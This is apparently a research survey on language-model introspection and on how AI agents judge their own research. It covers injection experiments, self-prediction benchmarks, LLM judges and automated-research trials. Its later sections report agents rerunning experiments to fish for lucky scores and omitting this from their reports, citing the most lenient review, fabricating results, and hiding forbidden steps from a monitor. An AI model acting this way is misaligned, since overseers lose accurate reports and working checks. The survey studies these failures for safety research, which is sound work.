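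Models may also detect more than they report. Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and researchers can remove much of this behavior by deleting one direction from the activations. In Gemma, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.78. In a second test, the researchers trained a fixed vector and added it at one layer, which raised detection by 75 points on 100 concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive in reporting and doesn't give it a new ability.

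In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that needs no judge to interpret the answers. The prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to give that word's label or answer "none". They read only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on text it has already written. The table shows averages over six ways of labeling the words.

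| Model | Right position, when there was an injection | "None", when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These scores are higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the researchers first searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the digits were in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 26 of 30 prompts that had none.

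Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Zou and colleagues found that a group of 32 "gate heads" mostly controls whether the model reports a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer mostly control where the model says the change is. To separate the two roles, the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%.

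When the researchers set the gate heads to their clean values, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still contained the location. One component can therefore contain the right answer while another prevents the model from reporting it. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference, since locating one word among ten requires attention heads to move information between positions.

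### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Injection experiments are artificial, so other researchers test whether models can accurately describe their own normal behavior. But an outsider may be able to give the same description. A model has privileged access if its reports draw on information about its internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone.

van Duijn and colleagues describe two studies that point in opposite directions. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. Song and colleagues asked models about their knowledge of language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to sentences. A model's answers had no special connection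 with its own probabilities. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues explain results like Binder's by similarity. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and nothing is more similar to a model than itself.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarizes a stricter standard that Song and colleagues proposed in a separate 2025 paper. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This standard is sensible for agents too, because asking the agent adds nothing if an outside model can predict failure from the transcript just as accurately with little computation.

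Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a set of self-prediction tasks called Introspect-Bench. The model has to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so that it can't simply do the task and look at the result. There are four tasks:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own response to a prompt.
- Predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
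- Work out which of five wordings of a question led to a given response.
- Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the same model can then guess.

Accuracy on the word task ranged from 38% to 60%. Every model scored above 90% on the clue task, which was too easy to reveal much. Overall, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). However, the other models had no training on the behavior they were predicting, so they were a weaker comparison than Binder's second model. Similarity could also explain the advantage here.

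The dilemma task is the most relevant to an agent deciding whether to keep thinking, because the model has to predict where its reasoning will end. GPT-5.2's quick forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its quick answers to the dilemmas were, but this may not reflect self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for a forecast made it spread its attention over more of the text. They suggest that it analyzes the dilemma more carefully as a result, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned one even without self-knowledge.

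In a study described by Lindsey and by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different features of the options. The model then reported those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. This is much closer to explaining a decision than naming an injected word is, but Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored the information about itself during training. A stored fact about how the model usually decides wouldn't reveal that it had decided differently in a particular case.

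### Explanations that don't need introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense needs both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. They tested each requirement against earlier claims.

Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a measurement of a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, which suggested that it could read its own activations. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the numbers that represent each word before the model's first layer processes them, and it matched or beat the model. When they repeated the task with an arbitrary measurement unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.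 The model had probably been sorting the sentences by meaning, which doesn't require access to its activations. Success probes had a similar problem when they detected hard tasks instead of failing runs.

Input alone can't explain Lindsey's injection results, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But the model might report an injection whenever something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone but uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they also often labeled the gaslight trials as injections. With "input manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "activation manipulation", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

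Even a model that passed this test might lack second-order computation. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on its internal state, but few people would call it introspective. Singh and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can't establish whether a model has second-order computation. Evidence about how the model produces its reports is also needed, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step.

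Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect injections but doubt that they detect what was injected. They ran Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections but correctly named only 1% to 14%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial information about the concept, its wrong guesses ought to be related to the right answer. Instead, it seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess a common, concrete word.

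Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- When the researchers prefilled the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 18 and 11 points.
- When they stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Right ones came later, at around word 43 for one of the layers tested.

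Models may therefore name the concept correctly mostly because the injection pushes them to talk about it, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that a "yes" can be unreliable. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a real effect remains, but it also tends to agree to strange suggestions in general.

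### Replies to the objections

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that some information about an injected concept's content does survive. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange, and removed it before asking about it. The model then had to give the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list of nine, so a bias toward saying the word itself would not have helped. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". These choices come from a layer close to the output, and the signal weakens in the last few layers.

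The same weakening hid the detection of injected thoughts. When the researchers asked directly whether there was an injected thought, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier states raised it to 39.9%, with false alarms at 0.8%. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient, Qwen reached 84% after a page of meaningless filler text. If an agent's self-report depends this much on irrelevant wording, its answer to a single prompt is poor evidence of what it can detect.

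Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim second-order monitoring, and they accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognizing them.

Zou and colleagues disagree with Singh and colleagues about what counts as introspection. They argue that detecting an anomaly is introspective access if an internal change causes the report, the influence stays inside the model, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They take the gate heads as evidence for the last condition, since a model that translated a disturbance directly into a position wouldn't have a separate mechanism that could hold the report back. That argument is reasonable under Lindsey's criteria, but it doesn't answer Singh and colleagues, who require a representation of the state and not just a mechanism that controls the answer.

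They also challenge the idea that any disturbance would produce these results. When they replaced the concepts with random vectors of the same size, the models located almost none of them and reported injections no more often than on clean prompts. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found conflicting evidence in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered, using concept vectors in half of the trials and random vectors in the other half. The model was right in 89.6% of trials, so it must have located at least 79% of the random vectors. However, their prompt had no "none" option. A model might have enough information to pick the most likely sentence when forced to choose, but not enough to overcome a default of "none".

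For self-assessment, how much the agent learns from anomaly detection matters more than whether the detection counts as introspection. A detector that cannot identify an anomaly's content could perform only the first step of Anderson and Perlis's loop, noting the anomaly. The agent would know that something was wrong but not whether to recheck a calculation, reread the request or start again.

### Noticing a disturbance and noticing a mistake

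In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) train small models to locate disturbances in their activations, and hope that a model with reliable introspection could monitor itself. For an agent, that would mean noticing flawed inferences. An injected vector puts the activations into a state that the text gives no reason for, but a flawed inference may leave nothing unusual behind. When an agent misunderstands a function and reasons sensibly from there, its activations may look the same as if it had understood correctly. A step that looks familiar can also be wrong, as in the faulty proof that a model approved for Smyth and colleagues, and an anomaly detector could flag a step that is correct but original.

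Locating a disturbance may also be easier than judging an answer. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from OLMo's activations. Very early in OLMo's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance (11%), the classifier was right 98.3% of the time. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, it was right 37% of the time, because an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network with or without training. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that success at locating an injection may not extend to explaining a model's reasoning or judging whether its answers are reliable.

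*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered models' computation while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, which is closer to an agent's situation. In some trials, the model answered the question first and then reflected on whether its computation had changed. Across eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, the reports were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). In two of the models, a probe detected the same changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer carried some information about the changes, separating altered runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

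Fine-tuning a model to report these changes brought its AUROC close to 1, so a model can be trained to report on its activations. Ferrara argues that anyone who relies on self-critique should first check it against a known internal state, because a model's account of its own processing can sound convincing but contain no information about that processing. Results for small models may not hold for the much larger ones now used in agents, and Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models tested.

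Lindsey describes earlier work in which a model's mechanism for distinguishing known names from unknown ones appeared to operate separately from the one that retrieved facts about them. Such a model could recognize a name, report that it knows the answer, and then retrieve the wrong fact. Its confidence would be based on an internal state that has little to do with whether its answer is right.

None of these experiments tests whether a model that gets better at noticing disturbances also gets better at noticing its own mistakes. Researchers could test this with the vector that Macar and colleagues trained. They could have Gemma judge right and wrong answers it had given to the same question, with and without the vector, and compare the AUROCs. A higher AUROC with the vector would suggest that the two abilities rely on some of the same mechanisms. If the vector only made the model more inclined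 to call every answer wrong, the AUROC would not change. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes reports more assertive, which is some reason to expect no change.

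## Judging results when a task has no agreed test of success

An agent whose reports about its own states are unreliable can still judge its work by results, but in research it often has nothing to check those results against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to explain how. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it can be about what a set of experiments implies.

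### Why research resists a test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to design a detector for distribution shift, which occurs when new data stop resembling the data a model learned from. The agent tried several signals taken from inside the model, found none that helped, and argued that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers whose question the agent was studying, called this step "a huge leap". A program can test whether one detector works on one dataset, but it can't test the claim that no internal signal would work.

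It also takes a long time to learn whether research is right. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to argue that science has advanced largely because later work corrects earlier misjudgements. An agent with a deadline of a few days cannot wait for such a correction before deciding whether it has finished. In safety research, the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

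The goal may also change during the work. A researcher who discovers that a question was badly posed ought to change it. When its detectors failed, the agent switched from trying to build one to arguing that nobody could. Such a switch can be a discovery or a way of settling for an easier goal, and a test written at the start can't show which. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar problem for agents that train themselves. Measures of success fixed in advance fit less and less well as the tasks and the agent's abilities change.

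Experts apply different standards even to a finished paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and only 12 or 13 are the same, they disagree on about 25. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but a reviewer who values originality and one who values thoroughness can both read a paper correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

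### Turning quality into a checklist

The usual substitute for a test is a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A person or a model decides which criteria the work meets, and

rubric score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model better at answering questions.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
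| Explains the question and earlier work | 20 | Yes |
| Describes the method fully enough to repeat | 20 | Yes |
| Compares it with a strong existing method | 25 | Yes |
| Repeats each experiment and gives the spread | 25 | Yes |
| States the limitations | 10 | No |

The report scores 90%, but its improvement isn't real, because some of the test questions were in the training data and the model had memorized the answers. No criterion covers this, and adding one with a weight of 20 lowers the score only to 90/120, or 75%. A report of a real improvement that left out the limitations and the comparison with a strong method would score 85/120, or 71%, so it would still rank lower.

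The rubric's designer could set the whole score to zero when a result fails the new criterion, but that works only if the designer foresees the flaw. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a favorable case, PaperBench, in which agents replicate published papers and the papers' authors help write the rubrics. Those authors know which details matter because they have already done the work, but nobody has that knowledge about a result that doesn't exist yet.

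Rubrics can also supply rewards for training. A judge model checks each criterion, and the weighted score serves as the reward in place of test results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) applied this method to questions in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. Compared with using a judge's single overall rating as the reward, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, so some of the larger gain may reflect skill at satisfying rubrics. The smaller gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond has known answers.

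Training may remove only the errors that a judge notices. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors in AI-made research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training with the original rubric above would teach the agent to state its limitations but give it no incentive to keep test questions out of the training data.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model often applies the rubric. It can score one output at a time or choose the better of two. The order of the two outputs may affect its choice, so researchers usually run the comparison twice, swapping the outputs the second time, and average the answers.

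Swapping the order doesn't remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. To measure it, researchers give the judge pairs that contain one of its own outputs and one from another model or a person. How often it picks its own isn't enough, because its own may really be better. The measure therefore subtracts an independent opinion:

self-preference = rate at which the judge picks its own outputs − rate at which independent judges pick those outputs

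If a model picks its own output in 70 of 100 pairs and human experts pick it in 60, the model's self-preference is 10 percentage points. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favored them. Hiding the author's name may therefore not be enough to prevent self-preference.

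On an open-ended task, an independent opinion is missing or disputed. Having two models judge their own and each other's work can provide a rough substitute. In Kaddour and colleagues' small test on software patches, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, but the gap was four points wider in GPT's ratings. If the two models otherwise judge alike, those four points are the sum of each model's preference for its own work. This total is much smaller than their overconfidence on the same kind of task.

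Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all err on the same cases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents share training data and methods, and often weights, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

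### How well models match expert judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the research proposals that experts prefer. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
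4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, reporting strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

Before the discussions, another researcher shared an expert's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements after discussion, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final 92 pairs. A stricter method, which uses only pairs where a single other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

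Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. More careful reading would not settle the 23% caused by different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% caused by different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them.

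The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The others all scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. A single model wrote both proposals in each pair, so a judge's preference for its own work over another model's can't explain the poor scores.

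Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the prompts. They had told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models focused on it anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Since its overall accuracy was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

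When Baig and colleagues showed the judging models the rubric the researchers had used, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, but Kimi K3 gained only one percentage point. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort. Strength on other tasks was a poor guide to accuracy in judging, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general agent benchmarks.

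TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may all be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether. Its 92 pairs are also unusually clear cases. For most of the original proposals, the experts' preferences were too inconsistent to serve as a standard. Even a model that scored 100% might therefore be of little use on a typical choice.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals, with labels based on reviewers' assessments of the methods. *TastyBench* instead uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Models predicted this rate badly, and the benchmark's developers suspect it is a flawed measure of quality. Reviewers could rate a proposal on an unfashionable subject as sound even if the resulting paper would gather citations slowly.

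### Agents that kept rejecting their own papers

Kirgis and colleagues went further and had agents do the research. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the human researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. Besides the detector, the experiment covered a question about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them.

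The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They had $3,000 of model use, separate computing credits and six days, including an extension. The personas paper scored 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled the technical work competently. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them quickly. The personas agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five hours.

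Small tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to abandon an idea. Suppose a method improves a score by two points, and each experiment has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. A single experiment will show no gain, or a loss, about a quarter of the time. An agent that abandons ideas after one such result will discard many good ones.

Each agent could send its finished paper to a subagent that saw nothing else and reviewed it like a conference referee. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it warned the agents of many of the objections that the graders also raised. On the detector paper, it pointed out that failing with "six hand-designed statistics" did not show that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's main objection.

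The reviews were milder than the experts', usually "Weak Reject", and listed fatal problems among many minor ones. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, though both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring worked fairly well but control worked badly.

The agents also gave too much weight to favorable feedback. They could consult three outside review tools, and the most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other tools gave far more critical reviews, but both agents cited the favorable one in their final reports.

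The quality of the self-reviews is uncertain because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. To measure how well the self-reviews distinguish good papers from bad ones, they would need some agent-written papers that deserved acceptance.

The study has other weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them toward weak negative results. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. However, most of the failures recurred when the detector task was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent used up its model budget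 in just over two days. Grading is also slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

### When the agent can inflate the score

A numerical target removes some of these difficulties but creates an incentive to inflate the number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the agents' gains with those of SDPO, a recently published method (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026). In SDPO, a model acts as its own teacher. It sees feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, and recalculates the probability of each part of the attempt given that feedback. The changes in probability guide its training.

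GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported more than this. They reran nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average score about three points above the method's mean. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol left its own out. Both also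 described their new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. An agent would have had a better basis for judging its success if it had read its transcript rather than only its final report.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had misreported results. Other research agents have done much worse. *Into the Unknown* cites a finding from MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which agents write complete papers, that about 80% of coding-agent tasks contained fabricated or invalid results. A paper with such results can still seem sound, so a judge that sees only the text may approve it.

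Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO, the answer to Epoch's task, in training, but neither fully solved the task. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement it and gave up after several bad results, although the method was known to work. This was a failure of outcome-based self-assessment, because early results from a flawed implementation are weak evidence about the idea itself. On more ordinary work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

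### Where measurable targets worked

Agents did much better when researchers gave them several targets and guarded the scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each behavior had three to five public benchmarks and five agents working on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

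The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. If any fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so a large improvement on one benchmark can't make up for no improvement on another. This avoids the weakness of the weighted rubric. A method also failed outright if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

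Other safeguards kept the agents from inflating the score. A separate program ran the evaluation, and the agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method before learning its result, and a monitor checked the code against the rules. One more benchmark for each behavior stayed hidden from the agents.

The top method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behavior in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a further test. When agents optimized for only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize, much as the AgentSWE builders' gains on visible cases mostly disappeared on unseen ones.

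A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, as the agents in Epoch's test had. Others had made their training data imitate the benchmark or hidden a forbidden step from the monitor.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviors, each taking up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

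The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. With the same two-point spread as before, luck alone would make the best of 150 equally good methods look about five points better than it is. The geometric mean also penalizes untested ideas heavily, since failing to improve one benchmark brings the score to zero. For three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero without harming general abilities.

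*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for judgement about experiments, uses a fairer comparison. Its 24 human experts spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature. At least two of them then attempt each task with the same time, computing power and coding agent as the AI system, and the best human attempt sets the standard. This method can apply to a task without a known best answer if there is a way to score the attempts.

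Differences between the tasks help explain why the agents succeeded here but failed in Epoch's test. Both tasks had a number to improve, but Epoch's agents had to match a strong published method, while Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat an untrained model and first drafts by human researchers. Short training runs also gave Chen and colleagues' agents many quick results, so a bad idea wasted little time.

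The targets given to Chen and colleagues' agents were still proxies. A model that stops lying on a deception benchmark may still lie in situations the benchmark doesn't cover. Bowkis and colleagues class deciding how far such results carry over as a "fuzzy" task, one that is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues' agents didn't have to make that decision, because people had chosen the behaviors and checked the benchmarks before the agents started work.

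## Judging reasoning when a task has no known right method

An agent might be able to tell whether its reasoning is sound even when nobody has decided what would count as an improvement. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research lab Ought argue for relying on such judgments.

People sometimes trust a conclusion before seeing any result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its plan and modules were well understood. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. A geologist can check each step of that argument, even though nobody can go back to check the date itself.

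Stuhlmüller and Byun favor supervising the process partly because it works where outcomes are unavailable. They also favor it because it avoids rewarding a system for gaming a measure of results, which they expect to become dangerous as systems get more capable. The hard part is splitting a long task into short steps that each make sense alone. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, an agent could decide which benefits matter, search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. If no studies remain, it could broaden the question and search again.

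A checker can judge many such steps without knowing how the project will end:

| Kind of step | What the checker asks |
|---|---|
| Inference | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? |
| Experiment | Do the two conditions differ only in the factor under test? |
| Citation | Does the source contain the claim? |

However, the telescope and the stone tools both had a known right method. Engineers had tested the modules, and geologists had compared magnetic dating with other techniques, so past results supported their trust in the process, but a new method has no such record. In a reply to Ought, one reader suggested that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome. That is good advice for a coding task with an incomplete test suite, but it is hard to follow when nobody can say what the outcome should be.

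### The value of a step depends on the value of the result

Many step scorers are trained to estimate how likely the work so far is to end well. In general terms,

V(s) = E[R | s]

where s is the work so far, R is the final score, and E is the average over the ways the work might continue. Subhnil and colleagues use this definition for mathematics, with R equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good step raises V and a bad one lowers it.

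If R is undefined, V is undefined too, and neither more samples nor a better probe can estimate it. Often the problem is milder, because R is defined but nobody can check it yet. The question of whether light needs an aether had a true answer in 1880, so a step in a physicist's reasoning about it had a value, but nobody could have labelled the step with that value. In other cases there are several versions of R, as when one reviewer values thoroughness and another originality.

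V also depends on which agent continues the work, because steps that once led to success are worth little to an agent that can't build on them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, replayed the opening steps of successful runs and let agents continue from there. On routine scientific workflows, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. On harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run.

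### Standards that do not mention the result

One reply is that good reasoning has standards that don't refer to R. A researcher should test hypotheses and take account of contrary evidence whatever the answer turns out to be. Ríos-García and colleagues applied such standards to agents in eight scientific domains. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. The model also recorded how the steps depended on each other, so the researchers could search for patterns.

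| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and doesn't use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The model's labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time on the 25 runs that people also labelled. The agents ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. The method still shows that a judge can find faults in reasoning without an answer key. If an agent ignores a contradictory spectrum but still names the right molecule, its answer is marked correct, and only a check of its process reveals that it may have been lucky.

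The same data show why these standards aren't enough. Agents ignored evidence most often on routine workflows (82% of runs), where they performed best, and least often on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), where they did much worse. Much of the evidence they ignored in the workflows probably didn't matter. To separate harmless omissions from serious ones, a judge has to know what the work is for. Similarly, an agent that never changes its mind has done nothing wrong if its first hypothesis was right and its tests supported it.

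Checking each step also differs from finding the step that ruined the solution. Subhnil and colleagues point out that a correct solution can contain flawed steps that the model later repairs. After a sign error, every later step may follow correctly from the one before. Even a perfect checker of individual steps might therefore flag a different step from the one that ruined the solution.

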